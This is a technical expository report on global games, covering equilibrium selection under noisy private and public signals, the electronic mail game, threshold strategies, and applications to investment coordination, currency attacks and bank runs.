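# Global games: coordination under noisy private signals, in one stage and in two

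## The coordination problem and the parts of the model

In game theory, a global game is a model of people who must decide separately whether to join a risky collective action that works only if enough of them join. Each person has only a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of how many are enough, and uses it to judge both how hard the task is and what everyone else will do. Economists apply the model to bank runs and currency attacks, political scientists to revolutions, and engineers to teams of robots that share out tasks.

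*Coordination, Learning, and Delay* (Dasgupta 2001) opens with a large group of investors, each of whom can keep her money in a safe domestic venture or move it into a project in an emerging market. The project pays well if a critical mass of investors joins, but if too few do, those who joined lose their stake. The investors make no agreement beforehand, and each is too small to change the outcome alone.

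The difficulty of the project, θ, is the share of all investors who must invest for it to succeed. At θ = 0.6, the project needs 60 percent of them, so a lower θ makes success easier. Many papers use the opposite scale. Dasgupta's θ measures how good the project is, and the project succeeds when the share investing reaches 1 − θ. In this report θ always means difficulty, so converting a result from such a paper means replacing its θ with 1 − θ.

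### Two ways to write the payoff

Suppose one unit of money returns 1 in the safe venture, while in the project it returns 2.5 on success and nothing on failure. An investor who moves her money to the project gains 1.5 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. Dividing by 2.5 scales the gross return on success to 1, the gain to 0.6 and the loss to 0.4. This gives the success-or-failure form that Dasgupta uses, in which acting pays 1 − c if the share acting is at least θ and −c otherwise, and staying out pays 0. The cost of acting, c, lies between 0 and 1. Here it is 0.4, the scaled safe return that the investor gives up. The expected payoff from acting is the chance of success minus c, so this investor acts when she puts the chance of success above 40 percent.

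*Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games* (Park, Touri and Vasconcelos, 2026) instead uses a linear form, in which acting gives a payoff equal to the share acting minus θ, and staying out again gives 0. The payoff from acting depends on how far the share is above or below θ, and it doesn't jump at θ. The linear form also appears in models that don't mention difficulty. In the bank run model in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling* (Morris and Shin, 2001), a patient depositor who leaves her money in the bank gets a utility of r − ℓ, where r is the logarithm of the return on the bank's investment and ℓ is the share of patient depositors who withdraw. The share who stay is 1 − ℓ, so her utility equals the share staying minus (1 − r), which is the linear form with a difficulty of 1 − r.

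For a project with θ = 0.6 and c = 0.4, an investor who acts receives:

| Share acting | Success-or-failure form | Linear form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In both columns, the payoff from acting never falls as more people act, while the payoff from staying out remains at 0. Economists call this property strategic complementarity. Each extra investor raises the payoff from acting slightly in the linear form, whereas in the success-or-failure form the payoff rises only when the share acting reaches θ.

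### When everyone knows the difficulty

Suppose all the investors know θ, and know that they all know it. If θ is below 0, the project succeeds even if nobody else acts, so acting is the best choice whatever the others do. If θ is above 1, the project fails even if everybody acts, so staying out is best whatever the others do. These two ranges are the dominance regions. The argument that private noise leaves a single equilibrium starts from them, although most interesting projects lie between them.

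When θ is between 0 and 1, the outcome depends on what investors expect each other to do, and those expectations are self-fulfilling. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no one gains by deviating alone. If all the investors act, the project succeeds and each earns 1 − c (or 1 − θ in the linear form). Anyone who stayed out would earn 0, so "all act" is an equilibrium. If none acts, an investor who acted alone would lose c (or θ), so "none acts" is also an equilibrium.

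Partial participation does not last in the success-or-failure form. With θ = 0.6, if 30 percent are in, the project fails and those participants want to leave; if 80 percent are in, it succeeds and the other 20 percent want to join. van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, make the same argument for any finite number of players who choose between a sure payoff and one that rises with the number of participants. The linear form has one exception, when exactly 60 percent act, because acting and staying out then both pay 0 and nobody has a reason to move. This balance is unstable, since everyone would want to act if a few more investors did, and to stay out if a few fewer did.

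When no investor acts even though θ is below 1, the result is a coordination failure, because all the investors would have gained by acting together.

### Two criteria for choosing between the equilibria

One view is that people will play the payoff-dominant equilibrium, the one that is best for everyone, which here is "all act". The players know that they would persuade each other to choose it if they could meet, so perhaps they don't need to meet. Van Damme and Carlsson trace this argument to Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining and think it comes close to assuming what it should prove. They propose a bet as a test. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is the best equilibrium, but you need to be 90 percent sure that the stranger will accept just to break even. They suspect that many people would hesitate even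 after a conversation.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten formalized this hesitation with the concept of risk dominance. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant action is the best reply to the belief that the other player is equally likely to choose either action. In the bet, accepting is worth −$40,000 on average under that belief, so declining is risk-dominant.

The same test applies to a two-investor version of the project, which Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, take from Carlsson and van Damme. With the sign of θ reversed, each investor gets 1 − θ if both invest, and one who invests alone gets −θ. An investor who thinks the other is equally likely to invest or stay out expects 1/2 − θ from investing, so investing is risk-dominant when θ is below 1/2. When θ is between 1/2 and 1, the two criteria select different outcomes. At θ = 0.6, for example,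 each investor would gain 0.4 if both invested, but staying out is risk-dominant.

Harsanyi and Selten themselves ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, so their theory still selects joint investment at 0.6. Van Damme and Carlsson objected instead that such theories postulate the uniform guess. To explain why a rational player who knows the whole game should treat the other's choice as a coin toss, we have to look at what the players know about each other.

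### The electronic mail game

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The two equilibria above depend on common knowledge of θ. In 1989, Ariel Rubinstein used the electronic mail game to show that even a very long finite chain of "I know that you know" can be of no help to players trying to coordinate.

In a version of Rubinstein's set-up, two investors, Anna and Ben, each decide whether to invest in a project. The project is sound with probability 0.8 and hopeless with probability 0.2, and only Anna learns which. If both invest in a sound project, each gains 1. Anyone who invests alone, or in a hopeless project, loses 2. Staying out pays 0. When the project is sound, Anna's computer automatically sends Ben's a message, Ben's confirms it, Anna's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message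 is lost with probability 0.01. Anna and Ben each see only how many messages their own computer has sent. On average the two computers send 100 messages before one is lost, so the investors usually share dozens of layers of knowledge that the project is sound, yet neither ever invests.

*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) sets out the reasoning for two generals who communicate by messenger, and the same reasoning applies directly here. It starts with the case in which no message has reached Ben. Either the project is hopeless, which has probability 0.2, or it is sound and Anna's message was lost, which has probability 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. The probability that the project is hopeless is therefore about 96 percent, so Ben stays out whatever he thinks Anna will do.

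If Anna knows that the project is sound, has sent one message and has heard nothing back, then either her message or Ben's confirmation disappeared. Her message is slightly more likely to have disappeared, with probability 1/(2 − 0.01), or 50.25 percent, because the confirmation could disappear only if her message had arrived. If her message disappeared, Ben is staying out, so the probability that he will invest is at most 49.75 percent. Anna needs a probability of at least 2/3 to risk a loss of 2 for a gain of 1, so she stays out.

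Ben has received one message but no answer to his confirmation, so he then faces the same odds about Anna and also stays out. The same reasoning applies however many messages they have exchanged.

Anna and Ben would have done better with less communication. Suppose that Anna's computer sends a single message and Ben's sends no confirmation. Anna is then 99 percent sure that Ben knows the project is sound, well above 2/3, and there is an equilibrium in which she invests whenever the project is sound and Ben invests whenever he gets the message. When the project is sound, they succeed together 99 percent of the time. Common p-belief is a weaker version of common knowledge, in which a probability of p or more replaces certainty at every layer. Each player must be at least that sure of the fact, at least that sure that all the players are, and so on. A single message that arrives creates common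 0.99-belief that the project is sound. The long automatic exchange never creates common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more, because whoever sent the last message always thinks that message is slightly more likely than not to have been lost.

Whether the two players can coordinate depends on the payoffs as well as the messages. Morris and Shin also consider a version in which both players suffer the loss when only one of them acts, so neither can protect herself by holding back. With the numbers above, this change lowers the confidence Anna needs from 2/3 to 2/5. Her 49.75 percent is now enough, and the two can invest together as soon as one message arrives, even with the automatic confirmations running. Investing is now the risk-dominant action in a sound project, and the unravelling stops at its second step.

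It is fair to object that nobody would design such an e-mail system, which Morris and Shin themselves call "artificial and foolish". Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, found that the result survives more realistic message timing and more than two players. The better reply is that people can end up in this position without such a system, if they get slightly different readings of the same fact.

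### Private signals and threshold strategies

Suppose each investor in the large group has done her own research, which gives her a private signal x = θ + σz that nobody else sees. The random error z is independent across investors and follows the standard normal distribution, so σ is the standard deviation of the total error, σz. By contrast, all the investors see a public signal, such as a published credit rating, and know that all see it.

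With σ = 0.05 and a true θ of 0.6, about 95 percent of the signals fall between 0.5 and 0.7, so almost everyone is confident that the project can succeed if people join. This is still far from common knowledge, which is easiest to see when errors have a hard limit, as in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998). If no signal is off by more than 0.05, an investor with a signal of 0.60 knows that θ is at most 0.65. But another investor's signal might be 0.70, and that person could not rule out a θ of 0.75. That person must also allow for someone with a signal of 0.80, who could not rule out 0.85. Each layer adds 0.10, and the fifth reaches 1.05, where the project fails even if everyone joins. In the other direction, the seventh layer falls below 0. So an investor who is certain that the project is feasible and not trivial still cannot rule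 out long chains of doubt that end in a dominance region.

Under such incomplete information, a strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every signal an investor might receive. The investors' strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if, at every possible signal, each investor's rule assigns the action with the highest expected payoff, given what she infers from the signal and given the others' rules. The natural rule here is a threshold strategy, under which an investor acts if and only if her signal of difficulty is below a cutoff x*. An equilibrium in which everyone uses a threshold strategy is called monotone. As Dasgupta explains, an investor who invests in such an equilibrium believes, correctly, that everyone more optimistic than her also invests.

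When all investors use the same cutoff x*, the difficulty θ determines the share who act. This share is the probability that a signal falls below x*, which is Φ((x* − θ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Suppose the cutoff is 0.6 and σ = 0.05. If θ is 0.55, then 84 percent act and the project succeeds easily. If θ is 0.65, only 16 percent act and it fails. The share acting equals the share needed when θ is about 0.59. This is the success threshold θ*, the highest difficulty at which the project succeeds when everyone uses this cutoff. In equilibrium, an investor whose signal falls exactly on the cutoff must be indifferent between going in and staying out, and with small enough noise only one cutoff satisfies this condition.

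### Where the model came from

The name and the method come from *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993). In a global game, chance draws the payoffs from a class of games, and each player observes the draw with some error. For games with two players and two actions, van Damme and Carlsson let the error shrink towards zero, a limit known as vanishing noise, in which signals become almost exact but never common knowledge. Players who repeatedly discard dominated strategies then end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. This answers the complaint about the coin toss, because the uncertainty about the other player, which Harsanyi and Selten had assumed in a particular form, now comes from the signals.

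Morris and Shin's 1998 paper applied the idea to a large group of currency speculators. A government defends a fixed exchange rate but gives up if the defence becomes too costly. The cost depends on how many speculators sell and how strong the economy is. Their θ measures the economy's strength, so a high value means the currency is harder to attack successfully, as it does here. When θ is very low, the currency falls without any attack, and when it is very high, even a successful attack would not recover the cost of trading. In between, the currency is "ripe for attack", and if θ is common knowledge, both an attack and the absence of one are self-fulfilling.

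That account did not explain why speculators attacked when they did. Morris and Shin cite estimates that the currencies of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism had been vulnerable to attack for at least two years before the crisis of the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its own. With a little private noise, the model has a single critical strength, below which the currency falls and above which it survives. This critical value depends on the cost of speculating and the amount of money ready to join an attack, so an economist can calculate how a tax on currency trades would change the chance of a crisis. That calculation has no definite answer when there are two equilibria and no rule for choosing between them.

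## How private noise leads to a single threshold

Suppose the cost of acting is 0.3, so an investor joins the project when she puts the chance of success above 30 percent. The noise in each private signal has a standard deviation of 0.05, and before the signals arrive, investors regard every difficulty θ on the number line as equally likely. After seeing her signal x, an investor believes that θ is normally distributed with mean x and standard deviation 0.05. The argument uses only this belief, which is well defined even though the flat prior has an infinite total and so is not a true probability distribution.

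### Elimination from both ends

An investor who joins does worst if nobody else joins, because the project then succeeds only if θ is 0 or less. An investor with a signal of 0.026 believes there is a 30 percent chance that θ is that low, so anyone with a lower signal would join even if they expected nobody else to.

Every investor can work out that the others with signals below 0.026 will join, so the worst case is now that only they do. If θ is 0.09, about 10 percent of the signals fall below 0.026, which is enough for a project that needs 9 percent. The project therefore succeeds at any difficulty up to about 0.09, whatever the remaining investors do. Joining is then the best choice for everyone with a signal below 0.119, and once they join, success is certain at any difficulty up to 0.17.

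The same reasoning also works from high signals downward. Even if everyone joins, the project fails when θ is above 1. An investor with a signal above 1.026 puts the chance of success below 30 percent, even in this best case, and stays out. If θ is 0.95, the project needs 95 percent of investors to join, but only about 94 percent get signals below 1.026. The project therefore fails even if all of that 94 percent join.

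Game theorists call this procedure iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies. Each round removes every strategy that does worse than some alternative, no matter which of their remaining strategies the other players use.

| Rounds | Success is certain up to | Failure is certain above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
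| 20 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| No limit | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The two fronts slow down as they approach each other. If a round moves a front to a new difficulty θ, the step is σ × (Φ⁻¹(1 − c) − Φ⁻¹(θ)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The step is positive when θ is below 1 − c, zero when they are equal, and negative when θ is above. Smaller noise shortens every step, so the fronts need more rounds, but they still meet at 0.70.

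*Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans 2023) sets out the same procedure for any finite number of players, whose costs and gains may differ. For each player, one sequence of cutoffs rises and another falls, and since neither can pass the other, both converge. They converge to the same cutoff at every noise level if the prior is flat, but with other priors only if the noise is small.

### Two equations for the threshold

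Nobody needs to run through the rounds to find where the fronts meet. As before, x* is the common cutoff and θ* the success threshold. An investor whose signal is exactly x* must be indifferent, so she must put the chance of success at c:

Φ((θ* − x*)/σ) = c

At θ*, the share of investors with signals below x* must be just enough:

Φ((x* − θ*)/σ) = θ*

The normal distribution is symmetric, so the two left-hand sides add up to 1. It follows that c + θ* = 1, or

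θ* = 1 − c

The threshold θ* does not depend on the noise σ. The noise affects only the cutoff signal, x* = θ* + σΦ⁻¹(1 − c), which is 0.726 here and approaches 0.70 as the noise vanishes. The same cancellation occurs for any continuous distribution of errors, not only the normal, as long as the prior is flat.

With c = 0.3, the project succeeds at every difficulty up to 0.70. If θ is 0.65, about 94 percent of investors join and each gains 0.7. If θ is 0.75, 32 percent join and each of them loses 0.3. The project fails at every difficulty between 0.70 and 1, even though each investor would gain 0.7 if all of them joined. Under common knowledge, this coordination failure was one of two equilibrium outcomes, but with private signals it is the only one.

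In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin use results by Sandeep Baliga and Morris to examine whether two investors could avoid a coordination failure by telling each other their signals. If neither gains from the other's investment when she stays out herself, there is an equilibrium in which both report truthfully and invest together whenever it pays. But if each does gain, she has a reason to make the project sound easy, and fully truthful reporting is no longer an equilibrium.

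Morris and Shin apply the rule θ* = 1 − c to lenders who must decide whether to renew a loan of 1 or take the collateral. Here c is the value of the collateral, which a lender gives up by renewing. In one of their examples, converted to the scale used here, the difficulty of keeping the borrower afloat is normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and private signals are very accurate. With almost no collateral, lenders renew at nearly every difficulty up to 1, the borrower survives about half the time, and the loan is initially worth about 0.50. With collateral worth 0.16, the threshold falls to 0.84, the borrower survives only about 5 percent of the time, and the loan is initially worth about 0.21. The extra collateral makes the lenders worse off because each knows that the others have less reason to renew.

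### What the investor at the cutoff believes

Rank gives a simpler explanation of the result. An investor at the cutoff needs to know what share of the others will act, which is the share with signals below hers. Her signal is x = θ + σz, where z is her error in units of σ, so the share of signals below hers is Φ(z). With a flat prior, she learns nothing from her signal about whether her error is high or low, so she still believes z follows the standard normal distribution. The chance that Φ(z) is below 0.2 is then 20 percent, and the chance that it is below 0.7 is 70 percent. In general, she considers every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. Economists call this the uniform rank belief, or the Laplacian belief, after Pierre-Simon Laplace's advice to treat unknown possibilities as equally probable.

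When everyone uses the same cutoff, the project succeeds exactly when the share acting is at least θ*. Given her belief about that share, the investor at the cutoff puts the chance of success at 1 − θ*. She is indifferent when this chance equals c, so the threshold is θ* = 1 − c.

In the linear form, the payoff from acting is the share of others who act minus θ. The investor at the cutoff expects half of the others to act. If there are ten investors, for example, she gives each number of others acting, from 0 to 9, a 10 percent chance. Her best estimate of θ is her signal x, so her expected payoff is 1/2 − x and the cutoff is 1/2 at every noise level. Morris and Shin show that the cutoff is the same for any finite number of investors from two up and for a continuum. With two investors, it is also the value of θ at which the risk-dominant action changes, because Harsanyi and Selten assumed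 that a player gives her opponent's two actions equal chances, which is the uniform rank belief of a player with one opponent.

This uncertainty remains even when signals become almost exact. Suppose σ falls from 0.05 to 0.0005. The investor at the cutoff used to know θ to within about 0.1, and now knows it to within about 0.001. But everyone else's errors have shrunk by the same factor, so nobody's rank has changed. She has learned nothing about her own rank, which is what matters at the cutoff, and she still thinks there is a 30 percent chance that fewer than 30 percent of the others have lower signals.

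The same fact explains why very accurate signals don't create anything like common knowledge. Suppose two investors in the linear game each have a signal of 0.6, and σ is 0.006. By Morris and Shin's formula, each is at least 99 percent sure that θ is below 0.8, each is at least 99 percent sure that both are that sure, and so on for ten layers. Yet both stay out, because 0.6 is above the cutoff of 1/2. As in the electronic mail game, the layers of near-certainty eventually end. For any boundary we choose, an investor whose signal lies exactly on it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other's signal is above it. So no upper limit on the difficulty θ is common p-belief for any p above 1/2.

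Morris and Shin argue that investors don't have to reason through twenty rounds of elimination to reach the equilibrium action. An investor can estimate θ from her signal, treat every possible share of others joining as equally likely, and choose the better action under that assumption. Away from the cutoff, the assumption is false but usually leads to the right action. In the example with c = 0.3, an investor with a signal of 0.60 would put the chance of success at 40 percent, when in equilibrium it is about 98 percent. Both figures are above 30 percent, so she joins either way. The method always gives the equilibrium action in the linear form, but in the success-or-failure form it gives the wrong one for signals between 0.70 and 0.726. This gap closes as the noise vanishes. Whether people behave as if they followed the method is a question for experiments.

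Economists can also use the three steps to solve applied models quickly. In the currency attack, let θ again be the share of speculators who must sell for the currency to fall. A speculator at the cutoff believes there is a 1 − θ probability that enough others will sell. If a successful attack earns 10 cents per unit of currency and trading costs 2 cents, she is indifferent when (1 − θ) × 10 = 2, which gives θ = 0.8. The currency falls if fewer than 80 percent of the speculators are needed to bring it down. Morris and Shin acknowledge that their 1998 paper misstated this condition and that Frank Heinemann corrected it.

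### The conditions for a single threshold

*Global Games* lists five conditions under which only one strategy survives elimination when the group is large, the prior is flat, and the errors follow any continuous distribution. The conditions appear here with the sign of θ reversed.

| Condition | What it does |
|---|---|
| The payoff from acting never falls as more others act | Makes it the worst case that all undecided agents stay out, and the best case that they all act |
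| The payoff from acting never rises with difficulty | Makes the best reply to a threshold strategy another threshold strategy |
| An agent with the uniform rank belief is indifferent at only one difficulty | Leaves the two fronts only one place to stop |
| Acting is dominant at very low difficulty, and staying out at very high difficulty | Gives the elimination a starting point at each end |
| The expected payoff changes continuously with the signal and with beliefs about the share acting | Ensures that a front stops only where an agent is indifferent |

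The success-or-failure form meets the last condition even though its payoff jumps. For each difficulty, the payoff jumps at only one share, so an agent's expected payoff changes smoothly if she is unsure of the share.

The argument requires dominance regions, though they may be small and far from any difficulty that the agents consider likely. If no project could ever succeed without participants, "stay out whatever the signal" would remain an equilibrium, since nobody would gain by acting alone. This dependence is the most artificial part of the theory, because an event that almost never happens determines what people do in ordinary circumstances, through a long chain of neighbouring signals.

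In the basic version of the result, an agent's payoff depends on her own signal rather than on the true θ. Morris and Shin then allow payoffs to depend on θ itself and replace the flat prior with any smooth, positive density. This requires that the better action in the dominance regions be better by at least some fixed margin, and that the signal errors have a finite average. The result now holds in the limit as the noise shrinks. If the noise is small enough, everyone whose signal is clearly below θ* acts and everyone whose signal is clearly above it stays out. This is because an agent with a very accurate signal cares only about a narrow range of difficulties, where any smooth prior is almost flat. How small the noise must be depends on how informative the prior is.

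Later theorists separated the uniform rank belief from the assumption of noisy signals. In 2016, Morris, Shin and Muhamet Yildiz gave a condition for uniqueness in finite games that refers only to beliefs. The condition is that the players are sufficiently certain that they all hold uniform rank beliefs, sufficiently certain that they are all this certain, and so on. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) extends the condition to a continuum of players, who need not share a common prior.

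### What complementarity contributes

The first of the five conditions is strategic complementarity, which means that extra participants never make joining less attractive. Without it, the elimination could not go from one round to the next, because knowing that investors with signals below 0.026 will join would not encourage those with slightly higher signals to join.

The two equations find only equilibria in threshold strategies, but if there is just one of these, the game has no other equilibria, such as ones in which investors join on some signals but not on more favourable ones. Vives (2007) explains why in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, for a class of games that includes these. If there is complementarity, and a more favourable signal makes an agent expect others to have more favourable signals, the game has a largest and a smallest equilibrium. Both consist of threshold strategies,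 and every strategy that survives elimination lies between them. If there is only one threshold equilibrium, it is both the largest and the smallest, so no other strategy survives.

Complementarity is not sufficient, however, and too much of it produces several equilibria. Vives describes uniqueness as a limit on how strongly an agent's cutoff responds to the cutoffs of others. In the example with c = 0.3 and σ = 0.05, if everyone else raised the cutoff from 0.726 to 0.826, an investor's best reply would be to raise her own by just under 0.09. Since she always responds less than one for one, only one cutoff can be the best reply to itself. Under common knowledge nothing weakened her response, because an investor who knew exactly what the others would do followed them.

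The two-player result of van Damme and Carlsson did not need to assume complementarity explicitly, because a game with two players, two actions and two strict equilibria always has it. Larger games may not, so it has to be assumed. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove that under this assumption only one strategy profile survives as the noise vanishes, for any number of players and actions. Economists call this result limit uniqueness. It allows an investor to choose how much to put in rather than only whether to join. With several actions, the surviving profile may depend on the distribution of the errors, though it does not in the project examined here.

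Their players are unsure about a single number that moves all payoffs in the same direction. Veiel (2025), in *Essays on Information Economics*, lets two players with several actions receive noisy signals of every entry in the payoff table, and finds that complementarity no longer guarantees a unique outcome. Uniqueness can fail because of a better response cycle, in which the players take turns switching to an action that gives them a higher payoff and eventually return to where they began. In one example, one player would rather overshoot her best reply than undershoot it, while the other prefers the opposite. The influence of the dominance regions can then cycle instead of converging on one outcome. Under symmetric noise and suitably concave payoffs, Veiel proves that limit uniqueness fails exactly when such a cycle exists and its actions are not too risky to play.

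This problem does not arise when players choose only between joining and staying out. Golden (2026) shows in *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* that in two-player games with complementarity, a cycle needs at least six moves and at least three actions for each player. Cycles are also impossible when the other player's action only scales the returns to one's own up or down, as it might if a single market factor governed all the payoffs. In that case, Veiel's theorem implies limit uniqueness for any number of actions.

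A unique outcome is possible even when each participant who acts makes acting less attractive to the others, as when firms consider entering a small market. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* proves that vanishing noise selects one equilibrium if the players' payoffs differ in a way that all of them know. The players then use different cutoffs, and the payoff differences determine the order of those cutoffs.

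### Bank runs, where complementarity holds only in part

Bank runs fall between these cases. In Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's 1983 model, a bank puts deposits into a long-term investment and promises a fixed payment to anyone who withdraws early. Some depositors need their money early, and others can wait. If the bank promises 1.25 per unit deposited but gets only 1 per unit by liquidating the investment early, it runs out of money when 80 percent of depositors withdraw.

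There is ordinary complementarity until 80 percent of depositors withdraw, because each withdrawal leaves less for those who wait. Beyond that point, waiting pays nothing, and further withdrawals only reduce each withdrawer's chance of being paid. That chance falls from 100 percent when exactly 80 percent withdraw to 80 percent when everyone does, so the incentive to run is greatest when 80 percent withdraw. Goldstein and Pauzner, in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, call this one-sided complementarity, since it holds as long as waiting is still the better choice.

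"Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs" gives each depositor a private signal about the investment's prospects and proves that there is still only one equilibrium, in which patient depositors withdraw if their signals are worse than a cutoff. The standard proof fails because a depositor with a worse signal expects more withdrawals, which may weaken her incentive to run.

The first part of their proof covers only threshold strategies. If a depositor's signal is exactly at the cutoff, her gain from waiting averages zero over the states of the investment consistent with that signal. If her signal is slightly worse, she rules out some of the best of those states, where waiting is better than withdrawing, and adds some worse ones, where it is not. The gain from waiting changes from negative to positive only once as the prospects improve, so her average gain falls below zero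 and she withdraws. The second part of the proof, which rules out all other strategies, relies on one-sided complementarity in full.

The proof requires a restriction on the noise. Goldstein and Pauzner assume that errors are uniformly distributed, so that every state that could have produced a given signal has the same weight. Morris and Shin extend the first part of the proof to other distributions, including the normal, in which a worse signal always makes worse states relatively more likely, but they did not know whether the second part extends as well. The restriction cannot simply be dropped, because when complementarity fails at the cutoff itself, some error distributions have no threshold equilibrium.

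When prospects are very poor, patient depositors withdraw whatever the others do, which gives the lower dominance region. The upper region, where they stay whatever the others do, is less obvious. To obtain it, Goldstein and Pauzner assume that an investment with extremely good prospects pays its full return early, or alternatively that an outside buyer would then take over the bank and honour its debts. Without such an assumption there are several equilibria, although the usual criteria for choosing among them still favour the one with the same cutoff.

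The uniform rank belief still holds here. When the noise is very small, a patient depositor at the cutoff considers every total share of withdrawals equally likely, from the share who need their money early up to 1. Goldstein and Pauzner equate her expected utility from waiting with that from withdrawing to calculate how often runs occur and how this depends on the contract. If the bank promises only the liquidation value of 1, depositors run only when early liquidation is the better use of the money. Any higher promise insures those who need their money early, but it also raises the cutoff, so runs occur at banks whose depositors would have waited had they expected others to wait.

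Economists had long disagreed about whether bank runs follow bad news or come from self-fulfilling fear. In this model, runs are self-fulfilling panics, but the state of the investment determines exactly when they happen. *Optimal Bank Regulation in the Presence of Credit and Run Risk* adapts the model by giving depositors signals about what the bank's loans would fetch if it called them early. The cutoff then depends on the bank's balance sheet and profitability as well as on the deposit contract.

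## When several equilibria return, and how far the noise decides the outcome

The threshold of 1 − c holds when investors have a flat prior and see only private signals. Real investors also share public information, such as credit ratings and statements by central bankers. Suppose everyone also sees a public signal y, which equals θ plus a common error with standard deviation τ. Private errors still have standard deviation σ. A shared normal prior with mean y and standard deviation τ leads to the same beliefs, so the results for public signals also apply to a normal prior.

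### The precision condition

An investor now averages her two signals, weighting each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If σ and τ are both 0.5, she gives the signals equal weight, so a private signal of 0.7 and a public signal of 0.5 lead her to expect a difficulty of 0.6.

As before, two equations determine the cutoff x* and the success threshold θ*. The share acting still depends only on private errors, so the equation for "just enough investors act" stays the same:

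Φ((x* − θ*)/σ) = θ*

The investor at the cutoff must still put the chance of success at c, but her belief now centres on m, the weighted average of x* and y:

Φ(√(1/σ² + 1/τ²) × (θ* − m)) = c

Solving the first equation for x* and substituting it into the second gives a single equation for the threshold:

Φ⁻¹(θ*) = (σ/τ²)(θ* − y) + √(1 + σ²/τ²) × Φ⁻¹(1 − c)

The left-hand side is a curve that rises from minus infinity to plus infinity as θ* goes from 0 to 1. It is flattest at θ* = 1/2, where its slope is √(2π), or about 2.507. The right-hand side is a straight line with slope σ/τ². If the line is no steeper than the flattest part of the curve, the two cross exactly once, whatever the public signal. If it is steeper, they cross three times for some public signals. The equilibrium is therefore unique for every public signal if and only if

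σ/τ² ≤ √(2π) ≈ 2.507

The ratio on the left is the public precision, 1/τ², divided by 1/σ, the square root of the private precision. Angeletos and Werning derive the condition in this form in *Crises and Prices* and credit it to Morris and Shin.

In one example, the cost of acting and the public standard deviation are both 0.5, so the public precision is 4. If σ is also 0.5, the square root of the private precision is 2, the ratio of public precision to that square root is 2.0, and the equilibrium is unique. If σ is 0.7, the square root falls to 1.43 and the ratio rises to 2.8, which is over the limit. With a public signal of 0.5, the equation then has three solutions, at θ* = 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. Only the middle one is unstable. If the true difficulty is 0.5, about 90 percent of investors join in the most optimistic equilibrium and about 10 percent in the most pessimistic.

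Near the limit, only a narrow range of public signals allows more than one equilibrium. With σ = 0.7, the public signal has to fall between 0.487 and 0.513. The range is much wider when the public signal is more precise. If τ is 0.2 and σ is 0.5, the ratio is 12.5, and any public signal between 0.18 and 0.82 allows several equilibria.

The limit also depends on the form of the payoff. For the linear form, Morris and Shin find that the equilibrium is unique for every public signal when

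(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π

With τ = 0.5, this allows a σ of up to about 0.72, compared with 0.63 in the success-or-failure form. An economist who thought σ was 0.7 would need to know which form was right to tell whether the outcome was determinate.

### Why more exact public news can restore several equilibria

A public signal helps the investor at the cutoff estimate how her private signal ranks among the others. In the most optimistic equilibrium of the example with σ = 0.7, the cutoff is a private signal of 1.38. Because this is far above the public signal of 0.5, an investor who receives it concludes that her own reading is probably too gloomy. She expects about 76 percent of the others to have lower signals and so to act, compared with an average of 50 percent under the uniform rank belief. In the most pessimistic equilibrium, the investor at the cutoff has a signal of −0.38,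 thinks her reading is too rosy, and expects only 24 percent to act; each investor's belief is correct in her own equilibrium.

The same reasoning explains why the condition contains the square root of the private precision. An investor's rank depends on her error measured in units of σ. When private signals are much more exact than the public one, an investor whose signal exceeds the public signal by d expects her error to be about d × σ²/τ², or d × σ/τ² in units of σ. The ratio σ/τ² therefore measures how much an investor learns about her rank from the gap between her signal and the public one. The ratio falls as private signals become more exact, and it quadruples when the public signal's standard deviation τ is halved.

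| Standard deviation of the public error | Largest private standard deviation with a unique equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.627 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.006 |

For the equilibrium to be unique, private signals must be about eight times as precise as the public one at the bottom of the table, but they can be less precise than it at the top. If the public and private signals are equally precise, the ratio is 1/σ, and the equilibrium is unique only when their standard deviation σ is at least 0.40. With less noise than that, several equilibria return.

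The effect of vanishing noise therefore depends on how fast each kind of noise disappears. In *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, Hellwig (2002) shows that the equilibria approach those of the common knowledge game whenever the variance of the public signal shrinks at more than half the rate of the private variance. If halving σ also halves τ², the ratio σ/τ² stays constant. If τ² falls faster than that, the ratio eventually passes any limit. Hellwig also shows that the same condition determines whether common p-belief approaches common knowledge. In the electronic mail game, Anna and Ben coordinated after a single message because it created common 0.99-belief, and a very precise public signal can do the same for a large group.

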